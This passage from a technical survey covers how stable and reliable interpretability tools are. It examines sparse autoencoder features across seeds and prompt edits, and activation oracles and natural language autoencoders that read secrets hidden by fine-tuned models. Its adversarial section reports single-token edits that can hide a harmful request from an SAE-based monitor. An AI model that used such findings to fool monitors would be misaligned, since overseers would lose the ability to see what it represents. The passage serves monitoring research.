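The reconstruction still jumped when decoder vectors were nearly parallel. In the TopK SAEs, features entering or leaving the active set changed the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation itself changed. The reconstruction error offset the excess. Someone comparing two reconstructions could therefore see a larger change than occurred in the studied model.

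### Changes to the activation and changes to the text

Editing the prompt instead of the activation tests the studied model and the SAE together, because the edit passes through the model before it reaches the SAE. A misspelt word often splits into different tokens, so the model starts from different inputs. A paraphrase changes several words and their order. Added words can change the activation at a later word through attention, even if that word stays the same.

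A change in features can therefore come from the model or from the SAE. If the activation moves a long way, the model may represent the text differently, and the features ought to change. If the activation hardly moves but many features change, the instability lies in the SAE. The SAE can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping the same features when the activation moves. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both the relative change in the activation, $\lVert h - h' \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, and the overlap between the two sets of features. A useful control is to add random noise of length $\lVert h - h' \rVert$ to the original activation and count how many features change.

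### The worst single-token change

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes that alter an SAE's features as much as possible. They tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a TopK SAE on Llama 3 8B. The texts were harmful instructions, news headlines, sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and sentences about art or science. For each combination of model, SAE and data set, they selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts.

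Their main measure is the share of the $k$ most active features that two texts have in common,

$$\frac{\lvert I_k(z) \cap I_k(z') \rvert}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in code $z$. They also checked whether a chosen feature switched on or off.

For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original harmful instruction to roughly 20–30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. About 90% of the chosen active features could be switched off. The features that were least active on the original text could not be switched on, probably because many of them were dead. Results for the other models and data sets were similar, so the problem is not limited to TopK SAEs.

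To check whether the studied model's internal representations had also changed, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise the general subject, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the token change, the share of texts in which the classifier missed the subject rose by 4.5 percentage points in one of twelve combinations of model and data set, and by at most 2.3 points in the others. They conclude that the representations stay largely the same.

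That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a linear classifier reads a single direction and an activation can move far in other directions without changing the classifier's output. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that minor input changes can have disproportionate effects on activations in deeper layers. Their test shows that an SAE's features can change drastically while a classifier can still read the general subject from the activations. Showing that the activations moved only slightly would require measuring how far they moved.

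Ordinary changes had a much weaker effect. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66–73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individually chosen features switched on or off. The chosen active features were the strongest ones, so the features that changed were probably weak ones near the cutoff. A researcher labelling everyday text can therefore have some confidence in the strongest features. Someone who uses them to monitor a system needs the worst-case result, because a user may look for wording that hides a harmful request.

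### Added context and small edits

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested ordinary prompt changes on a larger scale, using 1,000 prompts and 27 public SAEs (10 ReLU and 17 JumpReLU) for eight language models. They always compared features at the last token of a phrase that was identical in both versions of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Original features still active | Jaccard index |
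|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by another of the same type | 87% | 0.776 |
| Extra punctuation | 81% | 0.692 |
| Instruction about the form of the answer | 55% | 0.394 |
| Unrelated sentence added in front | 53% | 0.383 |
| Formatting label such as "Prompt:" | 52% | 0.381 |
| Distracting request added in front | 51% | 0.361 |

Adding an unrelated sentence thus replaced almost half of the active features at an unchanged phrase. At least in Pythia, most of this apparent instability came from the studied model. When Mei and Ma stopped the phrase from attending to the added text, the response of the most affected features fell to 5.5% of its original size for unrelated sentences and 9.6% for distracting requests.

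The changes were also too regular to be just noise at the threshold. Mei and Ma picked the features that changed most on one set of edited prompts and tested them on new versions. These features changed in the same direction as before in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of strongly responding candidates.

Even regular changes can cause errors in a tool built on SAE features. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six kinds of edit changed 4.2–9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, mostly on prompts already close to the decision threshold.

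### Paraphrases and similar texts

In a TopK SAE, an active feature's distance from the cutoff predicts well whether it will stay active when the input is paraphrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured this distance for SAEs trained on GPT-2. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

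They also varied $k$ and the dictionary size separately. When $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a fairly rare feature (one active on 0.5–5% of inputs) would survive a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made almost no difference to feature survival. A higher $k$ moves the cutoff down to where many pre-activations lie close together, so the share of texts with a gap below 0.01 between the last selected feature and the first rejected one rose from 10% to 54%. A higher $k$ should make jumps smaller, as in the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, but also more frequent.

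These percentages may not hold in normal use, because Huang and colleagues gave the SAE the average activation over all tokens in a text, although it was trained on the activations of single tokens.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features on new texts instead of paraphrases and found the opposite trends. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how often the feature was active on the new texts. In JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, this sensitivity averaged 92–94% with about 65,000 features and 85–87% with a million. At a fixed dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token.

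The choice of examples may explain part of this conflict. Ten of the 15 passages were those that activated the feature most strongly, and strong activations tend to lie far above the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted every active feature, including the weak ones that a higher $k$ adds. The dictionary sizes also hardly overlap, since Huang and colleagues used 3,072 to 12,288 features for GPT-2.

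Tian and colleagues' averages are probably too favourable, because the study excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own example passages. This removed 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. Even so, 82 of the 1,347 features with a clear interpretation were active on at most half of the new texts. Unsuitable texts do not seem to explain this, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

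Training can make features survive paraphrases more often. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that encourages features that are active on a text to stay above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, the survival of fairly rare GPT-2 features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no decline in reconstruction quality. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and survival fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B.

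Much of the gain on GPT-2 may have little to do with meaning. In a related measurement, retention of active features on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between this and retention on a mismatched paraphrase grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. The features therefore also became more likely to stay active on unrelated text. Some features respond to particular words or grammatical forms, and these should switch off when a paraphrase removes those words or forms.

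## Consistency of interpreters that answer in words

An activation oracle can give two different answers about the same activation because it is a language model, which usually samples each word from its predicted probabilities. Its answers can also change with the activations a researcher supplies, the wording of the question and the oracle's training. Researchers have measured how some of these choices affect accuracy, but they have rarely checked whether individual answers stay the same.

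### What oracles can read

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on a million examples: about 600,000 context-prediction tasks, 336,000 yes-or-no questions and 64,000 questions about system prompts. Context prediction needs no labels, since any text supplies both the activations and the neighbouring words to predict. The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the studied model. Researchers can ask the trained oracles any question, including one unlike those in the training data.

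Besides the secret-word task described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could reveal a user's gender, a hidden instruction, and the subject a model had been fine-tuned (further trained) on. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks. On hidden instructions, they were 59% accurate, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

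Facts about invented people were harder to read from activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 such people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. On open models, accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food was about 5% without oracle training and about 14% with it. Part of the difficulty came from the models being studied, which correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, close to the rate expected from guessing.

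### Tokens, layers and wording

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of method. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions named the secret word in 4.4% of cases when given activations from the whole prompt, and in 21.6% when given only the activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The whole prompt worked better on the other tasks. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which choice is right, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the whole prompt by default.

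The best layer to read activations from differs between models. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word in 6% of cases when given activations from halfway through the model, and in 41% when given activations from three quarters of the way through (23% in a larger sample). For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer was a quarter of the way through. These differences don't necessarily make the oracle unreliable, because the word may not be readable at every layer.

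Even the choice of software can change the oracle's input. One implementation of attention produced activations for Qwen3.6-27B that had a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to 0.97 with those from the reference version, so a replication with different software might give the oracle noticeably different vectors.

The effect of the question's wording is largely unmeasured. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported only the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Torrielli and colleagues used three questions but combined the results. Wording probably matters, because some wrong answers copy a word from the question, such as "secret". A simple test would be to ask an oracle whether a review is positive and then whether it is negative. Two yeses about the same activation would reveal an inconsistency even if nobody knew the right answer.

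### Retraining an oracle

Changing the training data or settings can change an oracle's accuracy considerably. Karvonen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and task, and training on all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten. Oracles trained only on system-prompt questions were sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Their accuracy on the gender task was 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best. Oracles trained on all three kinds of data gave stable results at all but the highest rate.

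Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a more selective effect. They kept the training procedure and the seed fixed and changed only the model that supplied the training activations. When that model was hiding a word, the resulting oracle tended to be worse at reporting that word but could often still report others. A simple classifier could still detect the word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had the information but left it out of its answer. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the studied model doesn't represent it.

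No published study appears to have trained an activation oracle with several seeds and compared the answers about the same activations. Similar average accuracy would not show that the oracles agree. Two oracles that each name the secret word in 21% of cases might succeed on the same cases or on entirely different ones. If their successes were independent, both would be right in only about 4% of cases.

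The experiment would be feasible with a small model such as Qwen3-8B. However, every oracle starts as a copy of the studied model, so oracles trained with different seeds would still share most of their weights and probably many patterns of phrasing. Some of their agreement could come from this shared start, as with SAEs that start from the same weights.

### Repeated answers and correctness

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle's confidence predicts correctness on the secret-word task. They used four oracles, for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. For each model there were 20 fine-tuned copies, each hiding a different word. Combining these with 100 prompts and three questions gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. They compared five measures of confidence:

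- the probability of the answer word in a single answer;
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agree on the most common word;
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is;
- the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high";
- the probability of the best of the 20 candidate words, when the method scores only those words.

The table compares confidence estimated from agreement between repeated answers with confidence estimated by scoring the listed candidates. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers.

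| Studied model | Repeated answers: accuracy | Repeated answers: AUROC | Repeated answers: calibration error | Listed candidates: accuracy | Listed candidates: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.829 | 0.057 | 64.6% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.851 | 0.147 | 53.3% | 0.936 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 0.724 | 0.177 | 59.0% | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 0.887 | 0.134 | 55.0% | 0.959 |

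Agreement between repeated answers is thus a useful sign of correctness, but an auditor can't read it directly as a probability, because it depends on the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make answers more varied. The table uses a temperature of 1. At 0.3, the Gemma 2 9B oracle was correct in 22% of cases, with a calibration error of 0.613. If it was overconfident throughout, its answers agreed about 83% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable temperature.

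Choosing the most common answer can't help when the oracle never gives the correct one. In 44–64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 answers generated at a temperature of 1 contained the secret word. Accuracy also varied widely between words. The Gemma 2 9B oracle's most common answer was right in 63% of cases for "jump" but never for "song" or "wave".

Scoring listed candidates worked best because it excluded generic words. Suppose an oracle gives the generic word "secret" a probability of 40%, "moon" 12% and "snow" 3%. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret", but if only "moon" and "snow" are candidates, "moon" scores highest by a clear margin. Almost all the incorrect free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and on those samples the candidate method found the right word in 32–48% of cases. However, the right word was always on the list. An auditor looking for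 an unknown objective has no such list, and the method would still select a candidate if the right answer were missing.

The oracle's stated confidence was useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53. In one example, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer about a model hiding the word "blue". Agreement between repeated answers was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

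Torrielli and colleagues also varied the strength of the injected activation from half to one and a half times the normal value. For three oracles, answers that stayed the same were more likely to be correct, but for Gemma 2 9B, this stability predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). An oracle can therefore keep giving the same wrong answer when its input changes slightly.

### Natural language autoencoders

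A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

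$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2,$$

so the text plays the role of an SAE's sparse code. Both models first learn from summaries that another language model wrote, which gives an explained variance of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions and raises the figure to 0.6–0.8.

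The loss doesn't require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often had the right theme but false details, such as a specific king's name when the input mentioned only his dynasty. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The result for repeated oracle answers was similar, but neighbouring activations share much of their context, so their descriptions can also repeat the same mistake.

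*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to testing a verbal interpreter across seeds. Bazzani and Mossing trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen3-8B with four methods and three seeds each. They report the range of scores across seeds, but not whether NLAs from different seeds describe the same activation in the same way. In one test, a judge looked for signs in the descriptions that Qwen knew it had invented a fact. Scores varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare training methods. An auditor with only one NLA could therefore misjudge how well the method detects fabrication.

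Training length also affects what the descriptions contain. After the first 100 iterations, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how Qwen had solved a mathematical problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace such information with details that help reconstruction more. As with SAEs, reconstruction quality alone is not enough to tell when the content of an explanation has settled.

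### Deciding whether two answers agree

Cosine similarity compares two decoder vectors directly, but comparing two sentences requires a rule for deciding whether they mean the same thing. Counting shared words is unreliable, because "the user is upset" has more words in common with "the user is not upset", which contradicts it, than with "the writer sounds frustrated", which agrees with it. Comparing automatic descriptions of SAE features poses the same problem.

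Tasks with one-word answers avoid much of this difficulty. Bersia and Gaintseva count exact matches, and separately ask a language model to judge whether an answer is a close associate of the hidden word. The second method allows for near misses but could also treat two different concepts as the same. Torrielli and colleagues look for one of the 20 candidate words in the answer and, if they find none, take the answer's first word. Two different wrong sentences that both begin with "The" would therefore count as agreement, which may make wrong answers look more consistent than they are.

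For longer descriptions, a judge could split each text into separate claims and check whether the other text supports, contradicts or omits them. Themes and details need separate scores, since NLAs tend to get themes right more often than details. The judge should also record how specific each claim is, because vague descriptions contain few details that could conflict. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

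A researcher could also compare two descriptions by turning them back into activations with the NLA's reconstructor and computing the cosine similarity, which should be high for paraphrases. But a person may still read the two texts differently even if their reconstructions are similar, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev in which descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations.

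### Shuffled and absent activations

An oracle that ignores the activation can still agree with itself. Suppose it answers "secret" 90% of the time whatever the activation, and gives a different word each time otherwise. Two of its answers then agree with a probability of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A control with shuffled activations would expose this by asking the same question about an activation from another prompt or model, chosen so that the right answer is different. If $A_{\text{same}}$ is the agreement between answers about the same activation and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the agreement between answers about different ones, a corrected score is

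$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{diff}}}{1 - A_{\text{diff}}}.$$

For the oracle that ignores the activation, both agreement values are 0.81, so $\kappa$ is 0. If agreement with different activations were 0.10 instead, $\kappa$ would be about 0.79. The same formula applies to two oracles with different seeds, where $A_{\text{diff}}$ serves as the baseline, as random dictionaries do for SAEs.

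Another control leaves the placeholders empty. Torrielli and colleagues reason that an oracle without activations would receive the same input for all 20 secret words. If it named word $w$ with probability $p(w)$, its average accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_w p(w) \le \frac{1}{20},$$

because the probabilities of the different words can't sum to more than 1. All four oracles were well above 5%, so their answers must depend on the activations at least some of the time. Actually running the oracles with empty placeholders would also reveal their default answers. Shuffled activations are the more realistic control, however, since an oracle never sees empty placeholders in training.

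*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar control to a different kind of interpreter, which ranks candidate phrases. The control swaps the activation while keeping the candidates fixed, and checks whether the ranking changes.

Passing these controls doesn't rule out text inversion, in which the interpreter reconstructs the input text from the activation and answers from that. Two oracles could agree closely because both recover the same prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this by giving the same text to three models fine-tuned to hide different words. The verbaliser gave three different answers, which text inversion can't explain. This control requires a verbaliser that still works on fine-tuned copies of its original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)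 found that verbalisers largely do after light fine-tuning, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested.

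## What agreement between runs shows about correctness and usefulness

A feature that recurs in every training run may still misdescribe the studied model, and a feature from a single run may describe it correctly. Comparing seeds reveals errors caused by randomness in training, but not errors that all runs share, for instance because the training objective favours the wrong features or the corpus lacks the relevant text.

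### Models that have learned nothing

If a score reflects what a model has learned, it should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for automatic feature descriptions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, Llama was given it with passages in which certain tokens were marked, and classified whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

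The scores from the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest models. In another control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The descriptions of the random networks' features were accurate in a limited sense, because a random network still responds similarly to the same word each time and an SAE can find a feature for that word. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. A good description can therefore capture a pattern in the text that the network has only passed along.

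Agreement between seeds did distinguish trained GPT-2 from GPT-2 with random weights. In the control mentioned earlier, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed with random weights, although many descriptions still scored well. Their description test was lenient. They report scoring each description on 14 passages, 12 chosen for the feature's activations and two chosen at random. If the feature was active in all 12, an evaluator that always answered yes would score at least 86%.

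It is less clear why the random network's features were unstable. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens but the SAEs had only 16,384 features, so each run may have omitted or merged different tokens. With a much smaller vocabulary, SAEs might find the same token features in every run even in a network that had learned nothing. High agreement by itself therefore shows only that the activations have reproducible structure. The comparison with a random network tests whether that structure comes from learning.

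### Agreement that says nothing about the model

SAEs that share a fixed random decoder agree perfectly regardless of what the studied model has learned, much like an explainer that returns the same scores for every input. Common tests of usefulness may not distinguish such SAEs from fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with baselines whose encoder or decoder stays at or near its random initial values. The baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, on a test of whether changing selected features edits one fact about a subject without changing others.

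In one of the baselines, each decoder vector could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If two runs started from the same decoder and their vectors drifted to this limit in unrelated directions, matching vectors would have a cosine similarity of about $0.8 \cdot 0.8 = 0.64$. Chance would give only about 0.10 for the dictionary size used on Gemma. The SAEs would therefore appear to agree far better than chance, mostly because of their shared start.

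A random-model control would detect both versions, because a shared decoder produces the same agreement on an untrained network. Starting every run from different weights would also detect them, because runs that each drew a new fixed decoder would agree only at the chance level, even if their scores on the usefulness tests hardly changed.

Neither control catches errors that the training objective causes in a trained model, because those errors can recur each time the training is repeated. In the earlier "lion" example, every run could learn the same exception to the "starts with L" feature, which would then look highly reproducible. Marks and colleagues also found false features that recurred between runs on synthetic data.

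### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by removing either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones from a GPT-2 SAE, repeating the draw ten times for each $N$. They set the removed features' activations to zero without rerunning the encoder, so other features could not compensate. They then measured the explained variance of the altered reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token loss when that reconstruction replaced the original activations.

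Removing the unstable features changed both measures only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The factor of four was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often and, on average, less strongly. At the average frequencies given earlier, four unstable features account for about 1.6 times as many activations as one stable feature, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

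The result is an average over all text, so it could hide the effect of an unstable feature that is essential for a rare kind of input. About 1,600 features were unstable in this setting, but at these frequencies they make up only about three of the 64 features active on a typical token. If an unstable feature is active on one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss over all text rises by only 0.00002. Measuring the loss only on tokens where the removed features are active would be a fairer test of their importance.

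Some features that appear in only one run also have clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe all the features of two SAEs and scored each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the features scored above 0.8. Features that recurred in more runs tended to score higher, but many that appeared in only one run scored well. One of these responded to definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language and scored 0.91. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation or short connecting words and scored 0.46.

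Paulo and Belrose chose examples that had a good description in one run and a poor one in the other, so these show that such features exist but not how common they are. All three unmatched examples they list concern legal text, including the Supreme Court feature described earlier. The second SAE may have divided legal text among different features instead of missing it. A classifier trained on that SAE's features to recognise the same citations would show whether the information was absent or only arranged differently.

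### Similar vectors and similar descriptions

Song and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions of matched features are. They matched features between two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by cosine similarity. GPT-4.1 described each feature from the ten text segments that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10.

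| Cosine similarity | Share of all pairs | Mean similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1 | 83.3% | 8.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 8.7% | 4.1 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 6.0% | 3.3 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 1.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.2% | 1.7 |

Descriptions agree much more closely when the vectors do, which supports using decoder similarity as a rough measure of shared meaning. However, each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the same language model wrote and rated the descriptions. The top group is also too broad to show whether 0.7 is a good threshold, because a pair with a cosine of 0.6 might have much less similar descriptions than one with 0.95.

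Individual pairs can depart from the trend. In the group between 0.34 and 0.58, both features of one pair responded to the word "yellow", and their descriptions scored 9 out of 10. A threshold of 0.7 would count both features as having no counterpart. But similar descriptions don't guarantee similar behaviour, because descriptions based on the ten strongest examples contain little information about weaker activations.

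### Stable effects from unstable features

*PhysSAE* claims that features can have a stable causal role even when they are not reproducible. The study uses three small networks for each of six differential equations, and three SAEs per network. After one-to-one matching, features from SAEs with different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35, and only 1–2% had a match above 0.7. The estimate used earlier for random dictionaries gives 0.31 for 512 features in 128 dimensions, so this agreement is barely above chance.

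*PhysSAE* measured causal localisation by removing a feature from a network's last hidden layer and calculating the smallest fraction of the domain (the range of positions and times) that contained 80% of the effect. The average was 32% of the domain for SAE features and 59% for principal components. The paper describes this localisation as stable and concludes that it belongs to the physics network, not to a particular SAE.

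The mathematics of the experiment suggests a simpler explanation. The output of these networks is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so removing feature $k$ changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\, W_{\text{out}} d_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation, $d_k$ its decoder vector and $W_{\text{out}}$ the output weights. Only $z_k$ depends on position and time. The effect is therefore concentrated wherever the activation is, and the decoder vector changes only its size and, if there are several outputs, how it is divided among them. Sparse features tend to have localised effects for this reason alone.

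The study's control supports the same conclusion. It compares features that track a physical quantity with features of similar average activation that do not. By the paper's own definition, the unrelated features had more concentrated effects in four of the six equations. The claim of stability is also based on comparisons between different physics networks, not between different SAEs for the same network. A direct test would find the feature in each of the three SAEs that best tracks a quantity, then compare the maps of these features' effects. Until someone does this, the legal features are better evidence that seed-dependent features can be meaningful.

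### Three views of SAE features

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features that a model uses. A category can be subdivided in many ways, so two different dictionaries can both be useful. This view is consistent with the existence of well-described features that appear in only one run. It also sets a reasonable standard for practical work. Someone who uses a feature to steer a model needs to show that the steering works, and failing to find the same feature with another seed doesn't change that result. However, accepting this view means giving up on checking safety properties against an objective list of features.

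Song and colleagues argue that a useful decomposition is much more valuable when it is stable, and that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. SAE variants with similar reconstruction can differ substantially in agreement, so researchers who report only the usual scores may miss a large difference in reproducibility. Circuits (descriptions of how features interact to produce a behaviour) are also hard to validate if the features change with every run. Song and colleagues cite the PW-MCC of about 0.80 reached by TopK SAEs as evidence against the view that consistency is unattainable. They accept single-run features for exploration but want measured stability to support claims about causes or safety.

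Song and colleagues make a stronger case for reporting agreement than for maximising it. A laboratory that selected methods by PW-MCC alone would favour a shared fixed decoder. They also warn that consistent dictionaries can still give plausible but unfaithful explanations. An average of 0.80 also leaves many poor matches. About 17% of the pairs in the table above have a cosine below 0.58, and the descriptions in those groups averaged 4.1 or less out of 10.

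Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a subspace may be reproducible even when single features do not recur. Their best evidence is that the main directions of one run's unstable features also fit the unstable features of other runs. This would explain how every vector in a region can differ between seeds while the runs still represent the same information. A researcher could describe the whole of a small subspace, such as a plane that contains the days of the week, and remove it from the activations to test its effect.

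The subspace found in GPT-2 is far too large for that. Its effective rank is about 500 out of 768 dimensions, so removing it could remove most of the activation along with the features of interest. The view will help someone label features only if researchers can divide this subspace into small groups that also recur across seeds.

How much agreement between runs matters depends on the claim. To claim that one direction suppresses refusals, researchers need a successful intervention. To claim that the model has a distinct refusal feature, they also need to find that feature in independent runs, or show that other runs represent the same information differently. The hardest claim to support is that a model has no feature for deception, because every run may have missed it for the same reason.

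### Rare and safety-relevant features

Discarding unstable features is most dangerous when the important features are rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows how strongly SAEs can favour common features, using synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on between about 0.0003% and 6% of samples, with an average of 20 active per sample. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and average number of active features. All four variants explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%.

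Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If they were exactly the most frequent, the three weaker variants would have recovered only features active on at least about 3% of samples, and TopK only those active on at least about 0.09%. These cutoffs would not carry over to language models, whose activations have many more dimensions. But the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score is possible even when nearly all rare features are missing. Different runs could also agree closely on the common features and all omit the same rare ones, and comparing the learned dictionaries would not reveal the omission.

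Features related to safety may be rare in ordinary training text, since few web pages show a chatbot deceiving its user or refusing a harmful request. Song and colleagues raise the same concern about features for minority groups, languages with little training text and infrequent behaviours. Researchers who ignore features because of low consistency may systematically overlook these subjects. In the main GPT-2 experiment, keeping only stable features would discard 48% of the dictionary, although most of the discarded features recur in at least some runs.

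An auditor usually loses more by missing a dangerous behaviour than by examining a feature that turns out to be an accident of training. It is therefore better to test an unstable feature further before relying on it than to delete it. One test is to add more text about the feature's subject to the training data and train several new SAEs. If the feature now recurs, it was probably unstable because its subject was rare in the original data. If it still appears in only one run, the auditor can check whether groups of features in the other runs carry the same information.

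### What a study should report

The number of seeds a study needs depends on whether it makes a claim about a dictionary or about a single feature. Song and colleagues found two or three runs enough for a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC. For a single feature, suppose it recurs in all $n$ independent comparison runs. The lower 95% confidence limit for its reappearance probability is then

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

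This gives 0.22 for two runs, 0.74 for ten and 0.95 for 59. A feature found in three SAEs out of three may therefore still be missing from most future runs. Few projects can train 60 SAEs, but researchers can always report how many runs contained the feature and avoid calling it stable from two comparisons. For a one-off project with a fixed SAE design, Song and colleagues accept that longer training may be a better use of compute than more seeds, if the researchers report the missing comparison as a limitation.

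A percentage of recurring features also needs enough detail for another researcher to interpret it:

- The study should state which random choices differed between runs, including the initial weights, the data order and the sample. It should also give the training length, since reconstruction can level off long before the features do.
- Two baselines are useful. Random dictionaries of the same shape show how much similarity chance produces, and SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the studied model show how much agreement arises without learning.
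- Results at several thresholds, or the full distribution of similarities, are better than a single count at 0.7. The matching rule belongs next to them, as does a statement of whether the comparison used encoder vectors, decoder vectors or both.
- Results should be broken down by how often features are active, with the number of features in each group and dead features listed separately. Grouping by each feature's own frequency avoids the bias described earlier.
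- A causal test should compare the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its match, on inputs where at least one of the two is active. Similar vectors are not enough, as Li's experiments on image models showed. The controls should be unrelated features with similar activation patterns, because any sparse feature may have an effect that looks specific.
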